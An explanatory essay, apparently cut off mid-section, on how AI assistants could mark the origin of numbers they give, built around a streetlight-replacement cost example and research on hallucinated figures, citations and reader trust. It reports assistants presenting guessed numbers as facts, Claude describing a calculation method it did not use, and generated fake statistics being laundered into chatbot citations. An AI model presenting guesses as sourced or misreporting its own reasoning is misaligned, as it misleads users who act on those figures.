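# How AI assistants should mark numerical guesses as their own

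## Where the numbers in an assistant's answer come from

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a few digits. To choose each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one of the likely ones. It produces numbers the same way it produces words, so a price it copied from a supplier's list looks exactly like a price it made up.

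The *origin* of a figure is where it came from. A *mark* is any wording, label or display that shows the reader the origin, and a *citation* points to the document that a claim is based on. A *bare figure* has neither a mark nor a citation.

The following case is invented. A town council asks an assistant whether to replace its 400 streetlights with more efficient ones. The assistant looks up the electricity price and the price of a lamp, and answers:

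> Replacing the 400 streetlights looks worthwhile. Electricity costs $0.16 per kWh and each new lamp saves 90 watts over 4,000 hours a year, so the town would save $23,040 a year. Each lamp costs $200 plus $90 for labour, so the project would cost $116,000 and pay back in 5.0 years. It is 60% likely to pay back within 5.5 years. The project's overall rating is 7 out of 10.

Every figure here is given without a source. The assistant read the electricity price on a web page and made up the labour cost, and the council has no way to tell which is which.

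### How a model comes to write a number

The simplest way for an assistant to produce a number is to copy it from the model's *context*, the text the model can draw on while it writes. This includes the user's question, any uploaded file and any web page the assistant has just opened. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier in that text to the point where the model is writing. *DySCO* (2026), a paper on long documents, describes retrieval heads, a group discovered and named by Wu and colleagues that makes up under 5% of all attention heads. As the model writes a token, a retrieval head concentrates on an earlier occurrence of the same token, so the model in effect looks it up and copies it.

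In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) put 540 questions about company filings to agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and checked the numbers in the agents' reports against the filings. The agents rarely got the digits wrong, but they often got wrong what the digits referred to. For example, when asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one member firm. The group held 2,854,645. Errors of this type, in which a number was copied or calculated correctly but attached to the wrong thing, made up 67.5% to 81.8% of failing claims, depending on the agent. They arose partly because the search step often failed to fetch all the rows an agent needed.

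A model can also write a number with no document open, because training stores many facts in its parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. When the context contradicts one of those facts, the model's answer has to follow one or the other. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied that choice in three small models of one to two billion parameters. They wrote sentences containing false answers, for instance that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. The false answer appeared either in a statement about the ridge or in an irrelevant sentence about garden seeds. The difference between the models' average internal states in the two cases gave the researchers a direction in which to push those states.

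Pushing the models one way made them ignore a false statement in the context and answer from training. On one set of questions, the two larger models went from almost no correct answers to 66% and 74%, and the smallest to 25%. Pushing them the other way made them copy from the context, and took only a tenth of the strength. Larger models may behave differently, but the experiment shows why finding a number in an open document doesn't prove that the model took it from there, since the model may have recalled it from training.

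An assistant can calculate within the model itself or use an outside tool. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without a tool. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by combining the helices for the two terms into the helix for the sum. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1 rather than these two paths. An assistant's explanation of how it got a number is therefore weak evidence of the method it used.

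With a tool, the model writes a formula or a line of code, an ordinary program runs it, and the result is added to the context for the model to copy. This leaves a *trace*, the record of what the assistant searched, opened and calculated before answering. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes an assistant for engineers who manufacture light sensors. Each of its responses includes a record of the tool the model called, the inputs the tool received and the values it returned. The paper argues that such an assistant cannot fabricate a numerical result. That may be true of the value itself, but the model can still attach a correct output to the wrong quantity, as GPT-6 Astra did with the 256 shares.

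A model can write a number even when it has nothing to copy, nothing to calculate from and no stored fact, because some continuation is always more probable than the rest. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

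Kalai and colleagues start from the fact that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen someone's birthday too rarely in its training text cannot work out which of 365 dates is right. They show that after the first stage of training, the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for that response, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that says when it is unsure.

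Anthropic found a circuit in Claude that holds back such guesses by making it decline questions by default. Internal features that respond to well-known names switch this circuit off. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact requested, the circuit may still switch off, and the model then produces a plausible answer. Claude may also guess when a task requires arithmetic. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one, though their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

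The numbers a model gives when it is unsure follow a pattern. Under Benford's law, which many real-world collections of numbers follow, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found the same bias towards small digits in a large public collection of training text. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote small digits too often, and the bias was even stronger in the first wrong digit of incorrect answers. These were mostly small models doing arithmetic, so the result can't show how far off a made-up labour cost might be.

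### The six origins

A figure in an answer can have any of six origins:

- A *quoted figure* is one that the assistant copied from a document or database it had in front of it.
- A *figure supplied by the user* comes from what the user told the assistant.
- A *computed figure* is one that the assistant worked out from other figures, with a tool or without. It inherits their origins.
- A *recalled figure* is one that the model reproduces from training, with no document open to check it against.
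- An *estimate* is a figure that the model produced itself for a quantity that has a true value.
- A *judgement figure* is a rating or a probability that expresses the model's own assessment.

A number's origin depends on how the model produced it, even if the answer claims otherwise. As far as the researchers could see, the cosine that Claude presented as a calculation was an estimate, and so were the three birthdays that looked like remembered facts. Recall and estimates are the hardest to tell apart from outside, because in both cases the model writes a number with no visible source. Estimates are easier to tell from judgement figures, because an estimate can be checked against a true value. The town will learn the true labour cost from the contractor's invoice, but no document can confirm the project's rating of 7.

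Here is the streetlight answer again, with the origins filled in.

| Figure | Origin | Where the assistant got it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 streetlights | supplied by the user | the council's question |
| $0.16 per kWh | quoted | the electricity company's web page |
| $200 per lamp | quoted | a supplier's price list |
| 90 watts saved per lamp | recalled | training |
| 4,000 hours a year | recalled | training |
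| $90 labour per lamp | estimated | the model produced it |
| $23,040 saved a year | computed | 400 × 0.09 × 4,000 × 0.16 |
| $116,000 total cost | computed | 400 × (200 + 90) |
| 5.0 years to pay back | computed | 116,000 / 23,040 |
| 60% likely within 5.5 years | judged | the model's own assessment |
| 7 out of 10 | judged | the model's own assessment |

The 0.09 is 90 watts in kilowatts, so four hundred lamps save 36 kilowatts. Over 4,000 hours that comes to 144,000 kWh, or $23,040 at $0.16 per kWh. This figure looks the most exact in the answer, but it depends on two round numbers from the model's memory. The payback time depends on those two numbers and on the labour estimate. If labour cost $150 a lamp, the total would rise to $140,000 and the payback time to 6.1 years, even though the arithmetic is correct. With the other inputs unchanged, the project pays back within 5.5 years only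 if labour costs less than about $117 a lamp. A marking rule has to cover figures like this one, which combine the model's guesses with other inputs.

### Origin and confidence are different things

*Confidence* is the model's stated probability that it is right. A confidence percentage can't replace a mark, because it doesn't show where a number came from. A quoted figure can be doubtful, since the supplier's price list may be four years old. A model with no source could guess that the labour cost is between $10 and $1,000 a lamp and hardly ever be wrong. If the answer had read "$90 (80% confident)", the council still could not tell whether a contractor had offered that price or the model had produced it. If a contractor had offered it, the council should ask to see the offer; otherwise, it should go and get one.

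*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. About 60% of the statements to which a well-calibrated model assigns 60% confidence turn out to be true. Calibration is valuable, but a perfectly calibrated model could still give every figure without marking its origin. The 60% in the streetlight answer can cause confusion because it expresses confidence about the payback time and is also a figure with its own origin (judged). The council can't use it to work out where the $90 came from.

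Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, made the same objection to research on calibration in language models, that a single value can't show the source of the information. They treat phrases that name a source, such as "Wikipedia says", as a separate class because these can strengthen or weaken a claim. When they added such phrases to trivia questions, GPT-3 gave more correct answers on three of four question sets. On average, it was less accurate with phrases of certainty than with phrases of doubt.

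Many languages build the distinction into their grammar. An *evidential* is a grammatical marker, often a verb ending, that shows what evidence the speaker has for a statement. In Turkish, both *Ahmet gel-di* and *Ahmet gel-miş* mean "Ahmet came", but a speaker who saw him come uses the first and one who learned of it afterwards uses the second. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* found markers of this kind in 237 of the 418 languages it surveyed. Some languages make finer divisions. Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, has an ending for what the speaker was told by someone else, and Khalkha Mongolian has a marker for what the speaker infers from the evidence. This is roughly the difference between a quoted figure and a computed one.

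De Haan distinguishes all of these from expressions of how sure the speaker is. The Dutch sentence *Het moet een goede film zijn*, "It seems to be a good film", can convey that the speaker has no direct evidence, and in that use it doesn't indicate how confident the speaker is.

In practice, people often don't keep a claim's origin separate from its reliability. Turkish has verb endings that mark whether the speaker witnessed an event. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences reporting news that the speaker had only heard from someone else. Only the trustworthiness of the source varied. It might be a text message from the municipality or the woman next door. With trusted sources, participants chose the "witnessed" ending in 48.5% of cases and the "unwitnessed" one in 23.1%. With doubtful sources, the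 shares were 36.5% and 33.9%. (The remaining answers used neither.) The ten language models tested, many of them small, did not reliably follow the human pattern. If Turkish speakers let reliability influence their choice of endings meant to mark origin, readers of an English answer will probably also take a mark of origin as a hint about reliability, whether or not its author meant one.

English source words, such as "reportedly", are a poor guide to that reliability, at least when the reader is a machine. *Manufactured Confidence (2026)* tested nine of them on AI agents that decided access requests using a false statement that Alice was an administrator. When the statement read "Alice is reportedly an admin", the agents wrongly granted requests in 60% to 85% of trials. With "rumor has it", the range was 0% to 35%. Both phrases attribute the claim to other people, and neither gives a probability.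 "Reportedly $90 a lamp" would therefore be a bad way to mark the labour cost, because nobody reported that price and the word doesn't tell the reader how much to doubt it.

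## Whether marking guesses is worth its cost

In the streetlight answer, the assistant could mark the labour cost with just "my estimate", and the council would know to ask a contractor for a price before relying on the total. But each mark lengthens the answer and takes some of the reader's attention. Marking guesses is worthwhile only if unmarked figures are wrong often enough to matter and readers can't spot the doubtful ones themselves.

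### How often bare figures are wrong

Official statistics make a convenient test, because each has a published value to compare the answer with. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that general-purpose chatbots "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". They asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the design and the results:

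| How the researchers asked | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

Since 34% of ten runs isn't a whole number, the percentages presumably count individual growth rates, of which each table should have 56. Loading the publication clearly didn't solve the problem, though five runs are too few to show that it made things worse. An answer that cited the *World Economic Outlook* would have named the right document but still given mostly wrong numbers.

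The blog gives neither the version of ChatGPT nor the date of the test. Current systems probably copy digits more reliably, as the agents in Zhu and colleagues' study did.

A smaller test gives a better idea of what such errors look like to a user. For the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of chatbots and search tools how much UK GDP changed in each quarter of 1973. They chose a year from before the web on the assumption that few sites would have the data. These are some of the answers, in per cent, with the official values from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in the first row:

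| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, first run | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek, offline | 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Llama, offline, first run | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
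| Claude | no figures | | | |

A reader who didn't know the answer would see no sign of error in the wrong rows. Perplexity gave different numbers on every run. Llama, answering offline from its training alone, gave first-quarter growth as 0.5%, −1.5%, −0.8% and −0.7% in four attempts. Google's search summary gave 9.6% for that quarter, although the correct page came first in the search results.

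Some of the mismatches may have been outdated official figures rather than inventions. The ONS revised its figures for the first two quarters of 1973 at some point between 2018 and 2025, and ChatGPT was off by 0.1 in exactly those two quarters, so it may have correctly copied an old release. When a chatbot gives only a bare figure, the user can't tell an old official number from a made-up one. These results come from a single hard question asked over two days in June 2025, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for chatbots in general.

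### What readers can tell

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change. Claude reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study, which Illingworth had written, did not look at memory. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) remarks that a figure such as 27% makes a sentence feel checked, and that nothing in the summary would have revealed the error to anyone else.

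*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging for marking because it means that readers can use a signal of the model's confidence. A mark that shows where a number came from might not work as well.

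Citations are now the most common sign readers see of where a claim came from, and many readers respond more to their presence than to their content. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, a representative sample of US adults, answers from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as gun control and inflation. Some participants saw reference links, which the researchers made either valid or invalid (invented or broken). Links raised trust on average, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones, but the effect of links was significant on only three of the nine questions.

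Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations linked to pages found by a search run after ChatGPT had written the answer, so even these "valid" citations did not show where the answer came from. Other participants got links chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

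Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without, and five citations did no better than one. According to the paper's abstract, the gain held even for random citations, but the detailed results show that participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. When participants checked a random citation by moving the mouse over it to see the address, their average trust rating was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. A quick look was therefore enough to remove the benefit of a bad citation, but participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any.

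A bad citation seems to help an answer more with some readers than with others. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between pairs of answers from models with web search. In its statistical model, an irrelevant citation raised an answer's appeal almost as much as one that supported the claim (0.27 compared with 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly placed citations. The town council is probably more like the *Search Arena* users than the researchers.

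People moderately prefer to see citations on sentences that contain numbers. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, gave 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which of the two should have a citation. People picked sentences with numbers in 61.9% of cases, where indifference would give about 50%. Their preference for citations on medical claims was stronger. The eleven models tested picked sentences with numbers in 48.0% (Mistral Small) to 61.6% (GPT-5) of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 also came within a percentage point of the human rate. The "numbers" category included dates, so the study doesn't show how strongly people want a source for a price or a percentage.

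### How a guess becomes a source

A wrong number does more harm if the first reader passes it on. Metehan Yesilyurt, a researcher at Peec AI, tested how far made-up statistics could spread. Peec AI sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers. In March 2026 Yesilyurt bought a new domain, stateglobe.com, and had GPT-4.1 write about 50,000 pages of statistics in one day, on subjects such as e-commerce and social media in 200 countries. Nobody checked the numbers, and the experiment cost about $50.

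Yesilyurt (2026) recounts in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* that, seven months later, the numbers had appeared in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic paper and an Indian business publication. More than 330 other domains linked to the site, including Shopify's and DHL's. ChatGPT had opened the site's pages about 72,000 times in the previous 30 days while answering users. Google had indexed nearly all of the pages within a week, but two search updates soon made them almost invisible in its results.

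Cornelißen (2026), in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, gives reasons for caution. The counts come from Yesilyurt's own tools, so outsiders can't verify them, and the experiment covered only ChatGPT. Yesilyurt's employer also benefits from the conclusion that published statistics attract AI citations. The 72,000 figure counts page fetches, and ChatGPT may not have repeated a number from the page each time.

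Yesilyurt calls the process "citation laundering". GPT-4.1 produced estimates, and the website presented them as findings. By the time ChatGPT fetched them, they were quoted figures with a source. Even an honest mark in ChatGPT's answer would have read "from stateglobe.com". Marking can't stop someone who deliberately publishes false statistics, because that person will leave the marks out.

Marking guesses could help when people pass on a guess without knowing that it is one. In 2026 the accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, examined the report's 45 references. According to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), GPTZero found that only five pointed accurately to real sources and judged about half of the report's claims to be invented or wrongly attributed. Some of the false claims had already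 reached ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of the known examples are statements about companies rather than figures, but a made-up market size could have spread the same way.

Such material doesn't always spread. In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers had no such success with most of the other topics they tried. An invented term has no competing pages, and the same is true of many obscure statistics.

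### Clutter, hedging and marks that readers ignore

The streetlight answer has eleven figures in five sentences, and a label on each would make it tiresome to read. AI answers already contain many citations. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) counted an average of 12.6 per question from ChatGPT and 52.2 from Grok. Ando and Harada cite earlier research that links too many citations to lower satisfaction and less accurate decisions.

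Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) measured part of this drawback in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* by reanalysing 12,249 of the *SciArena* comparisons, controlling for the length and content of the answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. *Search Arena*'s users, by contrast, preferred more citations. The penalty is small even among researchers, and it applies to citations, which take up less room than a phrase such as "my estimate", but it is still a reason to mark guesses selectively.

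Marking a guess is different from over-hedging. An assistant that adds "approximately" and "this may vary" to every number doesn't help the reader choose which ones to check. "The $90 for labour is my own estimate" makes a definite claim, which can be true or false, about one figure.

In a more troubling result for marking, Li and Aral found that coloured highlights showing where the AI was more or less certain lowered trust in its answers, even in the version that marked some passages as highly certain. People who saw the highlights also clicked less and spent less time on the answer than people who saw it plain, whereas reference links increased both. If marks of origin had the same effect as the highlights, the council might trust the whole answer less and never call a contractor. A mark that includes the next step, such as "my estimate, ask a contractor", might avoid this, but Li and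 Aral did not test such wording.

Readers may also stop noticing marks. Nellis and Furness expect users to ignore chatbots' quality warnings over time. In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) says the "biggest fear" is that people will ignore the AI disclaimer because the results look plausible. In one plausible-looking result on Tebrake's slides, a chatbot gave a debt figure of 117.1, while the IMF's publication had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt.

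These are predictions that experienced people made without measurements, and they concern disclaimers that are the same under every answer. Readers lose little by ignoring such a disclaimer, because it gives them no reason to doubt one number more than another. If the assistant marks only the labour cost, readers can see which number to doubt more. Marking everything would remove that advantage, so clutter and inattention are largely the same problem. Readers might stop noticing even a selective mark after months of use, and a single-session experiment can't rule that out.

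### What happens to the figures without a mark

If an assistant marks some of its guesses, readers may conclude that the rest of its numbers are sound. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this effect with news headlines. They showed people true and false headlines, with warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But the false headlines without warnings seemed more accurate to these people than to a control group that saw no warnings. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment on which headlines people would consider sharing.

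When an assistant marks some of its guesses, it can be reasonable for a reader to trust the unmarked figures more. Suppose an answer has ten figures, four of which are guesses. With no marks, 40% of the unmarked figures are guesses. If the assistant marks three of the four, only one of the seven remaining figures is a guess, or about 14%. A reader who now trusts an unmarked figure more is right to do so on average. But it is a mistake to assume that none of the seven is a guess, and a reader who does so will be misled more by the missed guess than if nothing had been marked.

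In the streetlight answer, marking only the labour cost would suggest that the assistant had looked up the 4,000 hours of use a year, which it actually recalled from training. This would matter because the savings are proportional to the hours of use. At 3,000 hours, the town would save $17,280 a year and the project would take 6.7 years to pay back.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that adding a "verified" label to some of the true headlines removed the effect and even reversed it slightly, because a headline with no label no longer looked as if it had passed a check. An assistant can do the equivalent by citing a source for the figures it looked up as well as marking those it guessed. A figure with neither a citation nor a mark then has no apparent origin, and a careful reader will ask where it came from. Headlines differ from numbers in an AI answer, so the effect may not be the same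 size. The citations also have to be right, because readers trust wrong ones too.

### Guess, search or decline

A rule that permits any number marked as a guess could encourage guessing, because searching takes time and can fail, while an estimate is always available. Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess makes this worry credible. The result might resemble the 1973 test, where DeepSeek's offline version offered 4%, 3%, 5% and −2% only as example numbers. This was honest, but of no use to someone who wanted the official record.

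But models already guess without permission, as the three false birthdays showed. Marking at least makes the guesses countable, because a company doesn't first have to find them. It can log how many figures its assistant marks as estimates, then check a sample to see how many the assistant could have looked up. If that share rises after the rule comes in, the assistant is marking guesses instead of looking figures up. A marking rule should therefore come with a second rule requiring the assistant to look for a published value before it estimates one.

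Some would ban guesses altogether, and for official statistics they have a good case. The IMF's StatGPT uses a language model only to turn a request into a structured query, then gets the number from the databases of official statistical agencies. Tebrake and colleagues say that users get the exact published figure every time. Nellis and Furness, who had seen only demonstrations in 2025, thought the approach was sound but noted that it did not yet cover the UK's national data services.

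A query can still specify the wrong source or measure. Tebrake's slides list 20 possible sources for a request about growth and inflation in the G7, and 11 measures it might refer to, including several price indexes. The database will return an exact value for whichever measure the query specifies. Choosing the wrong one is the same type of error as the 256 shares in Zhu and colleagues' study, and a reader may catch it if the citation names the series.

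When an official value exists but the assistant's search fails to find it, declining is usually better than guessing. Claude gave no figures for 1973 but pointed to the right sources, so the user could open the page and copy the values. That was more useful than Perplexity's four wrong numbers, whether or not they were marked as guesses.

Many of the numbers people need aren't published, such as the labour cost of changing a streetlight in this town. If the assistant declined to estimate it, the council would learn that the lamps cost $80,000 but would have no total. With a marked guess of $90 a lamp, the council gets a provisional payback time and knows which input to replace.

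Whether that guess is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose labour could plausibly cost anything from $60 to $150 a lamp, giving a payback time of 4.5 to 6.1 years. If the council accepts any project that pays back within ten years, the guess is enough to go ahead with planning, because labour would have to cost more than $376 a lamp for the project to miss that limit. If the limit is 5.5 years, the guess is too imprecise to show whether the project meets it. The assistant could then leave out the estimate and give the highest labour cost that meets the limit, about $117 a lamp, for the council to compare with a contractor's price.

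A marked guess is most useful when no published value is available, the likely error is small enough for the decision, and the reader can replace the number before committing money. It is least useful when the number will be repeated as a fact. If an analyst needs the 1973 growth rates for a published table, the assistant should supply the ONS figures or leave the cells empty, because the next person to copy the table may well leave out the mark.

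## Which figures need a mark

An assistant should mark a figure when a reader would otherwise assume it had a source and that mistake could affect what someone does. The $90 for labour in the streetlight answer clearly qualifies. The payback time, which the assistant calculated correctly, and the 4,000 hours of use a year, which it remembered, are less clear cases. Intelligence analysts, statisticians and grant-makers already have rules for such cases that go further than what AI companies ask of their models.

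### Rules that people already follow

One standard in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its current form in 2015, requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. A separate standard covers uncertainty and defines a scale of terms, on which "likely" means 55% to 80%. An analyst who calls an attack "likely" has expressed a probability, but must still show which parts of the argument came from reports and which are the analyst's own.

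ICD 203 requires analysts to state an assumption only when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what would change if the assumption were wrong. The labour cost meets both conditions, because the payback time depends on it and the assistant had no contractor's price.

Official statistics can carry a one-letter status code. Statistical offices, central banks and international organisations exchange data in a format called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), whose standard list includes A for a normal value, E for an estimated one, P for provisional and I for imputed. A national office can use E for a value it estimated from incomplete data. An international organisation uses I when it fills a gap in a country's series with its own number. Readers can therefore tell from the code who made the estimate. An assistant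 that makes up a labour cost is in the same position as the international organisation. If it marked the figure only as "estimated", the council wouldn't know whether the estimate came from a contractor.

The same list marks low reliability separately from origin, with the code U. A value with no code counts as normal. That default is reasonable when an agency codes its exceptions consistently, but readers can't yet assume that an AI assistant does the same.

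In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, advised writers to indicate how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. This support can range from careful study of research that the writer is qualified to assess to "a vague impression". In one of his own reports, Muehlhauser guessed that a better measure of sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop. He added that such numbers came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten.

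Muehlhauser doesn't recommend this much care for every claim. One review by the charity evaluator GiveWell has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser considers that level of detail too much work for most analysts. An assistant can write endnotes with almost no effort, but its readers still have to spend time reading them.

### What AI developers ask of their models

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, tells models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). A model that is unsure of a number should round it, write "about" or "around", and give a range where appropriate. It should not express its uncertainty as a percentage unless asked. In one example, a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, and the model should answer "Estimates suggest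 that over 100 species" rather than "127 species".

Rounding removes the false precision but doesn't show where the number came from. "Estimates suggest" implies that researchers have published estimates, which is true if the model is recalling them. If the model produced the number itself, the phrase falsely implies that the guess has a source, as "reportedly $90 a lamp" would.

OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An unmarked guess that happens to be right therefore ranks best, but the council has to decide before it knows whether the guess was right.

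Other parts of the 2025 edition come closer to a rule about origin. One says that models should not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, which arguably includes the fact that the assistant made up the labour cost. Another suggests phrases for expressing uncertainty, such as "if my calculations are correct" and "if my sources are correct", from which the reader can at least tell whether a number rests on a calculation or a source.

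OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle a user's unsupported premises. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values. One of these, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". The word "does" could cover whether the model looked a number up.

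The October update also removed much of the detailed style guidance, possibly including the advice on rounding, so anyone relying on that advice should check the current edition. The general approach has probably survived, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which guides the training of Anthropic's models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They want Claude to be honest, which includes conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has and not creating false impressions. An unmarked $90 beside two cited prices could create a false impression, but the constitution has no specific rule about where figures come from. Its guidance here, like OpenAI's 2025 guidance on uncertainty, deals mainly with confidence.

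Askell and colleagues believe that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour can change its broader character. If it were trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, for instance, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A model trained to label every number might learn the same lesson, which is a reason to be careful about adding such a rule.

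They also accept that rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, and that rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious or judgement may not be robust enough. Claude's judgement about its own methods isn't robust. When it added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the 1, but it had used a different method. This supports a firm rule that estimates need a mark, while leaving the model to judge which figures matter to the reader.

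### The rule, origin by origin

For each figure in a draft answer, the assistant can go through four steps:

1. If nobody is likely to act on the figure or repeat it, leave it out or leave it bare.
2. If a published value probably exists, look it up and cite it.
3. If not, treat the figure according to its origin, as in the table below.
4. Check every result that depends on a figure marked in step 3.

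| Origin | What to do | Streetlight answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | Cite the source. Add a mark if the source presents the figure as an estimate. | Cite $0.16 per kWh and $200 a lamp |
| Supplied by the user | Leave it bare, unless other people will read the answer. | Leave 400 streetlights bare |
| Computed | Show the inputs. Mark the result if a doubtful input could change it enough to matter. | Mark the savings, total cost and payback time |
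| Recalled | Mark it if the search fails, unless it is common knowledge that doesn't change. | Mark 90 watts and 4,000 hours |
| Estimated | Mark it. | Mark $90 for labour |
| Judged | Mark it as the assistant's own view and give the basis, or leave it out. | Mark the 60%, drop the 7 out of 10 |

A quoted figure usually needs no separate mark, because the citation shows where it came from and lets the reader check it. An estimate has no document behind it, so the reader can't tell where it came from unless the assistant says so. Estimates therefore get the strictest treatment in the table.

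Users normally recognise their own numbers, so these don't need a mark unless the user was unsure about one. Suppose the council had written, "Labour is about $90 a lamp, isn't it?" If the assistant uses $90 in the calculation without comment, the council may take this as confirmation. The assistant should say that the figure is the council's and that it hasn't checked it. In a report for other readers, it should do the same with all the user's figures, because those readers don't know which figures the user supplied.

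Judgement figures need a mark because no document will show whether they are right. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec calls for opinions to be framed as subjective, which would cover a rating. The 7 out of 10 has no stated scale or criteria, and the council didn't ask for it, so the assistant should drop it. The 60% is more useful if the council knows what it is based on. It is mostly the model's opinion about contractors' prices, since the project meets the 5.5-year limit only if labour is cheap enough.

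A probability can be a computed figure or a judgement figure. Muehlhauser cites David Roodman's estimate that the chance of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859 is 0.70% per decade. This is a computed figure because it came from a statistical model, and a reader can examine the data and the method. Muehlhauser also gave probabilities that various animals are conscious, but admitted having little insight into why those numbers had come to mind. Language models have similarly little insight into where their own ratings come from.

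### Computed figures

Correct arithmetic can't make a result more certain than the numbers that went into it. The payback time in years is

(lamp price + labour) / (kilowatts saved × hours per year × electricity price)

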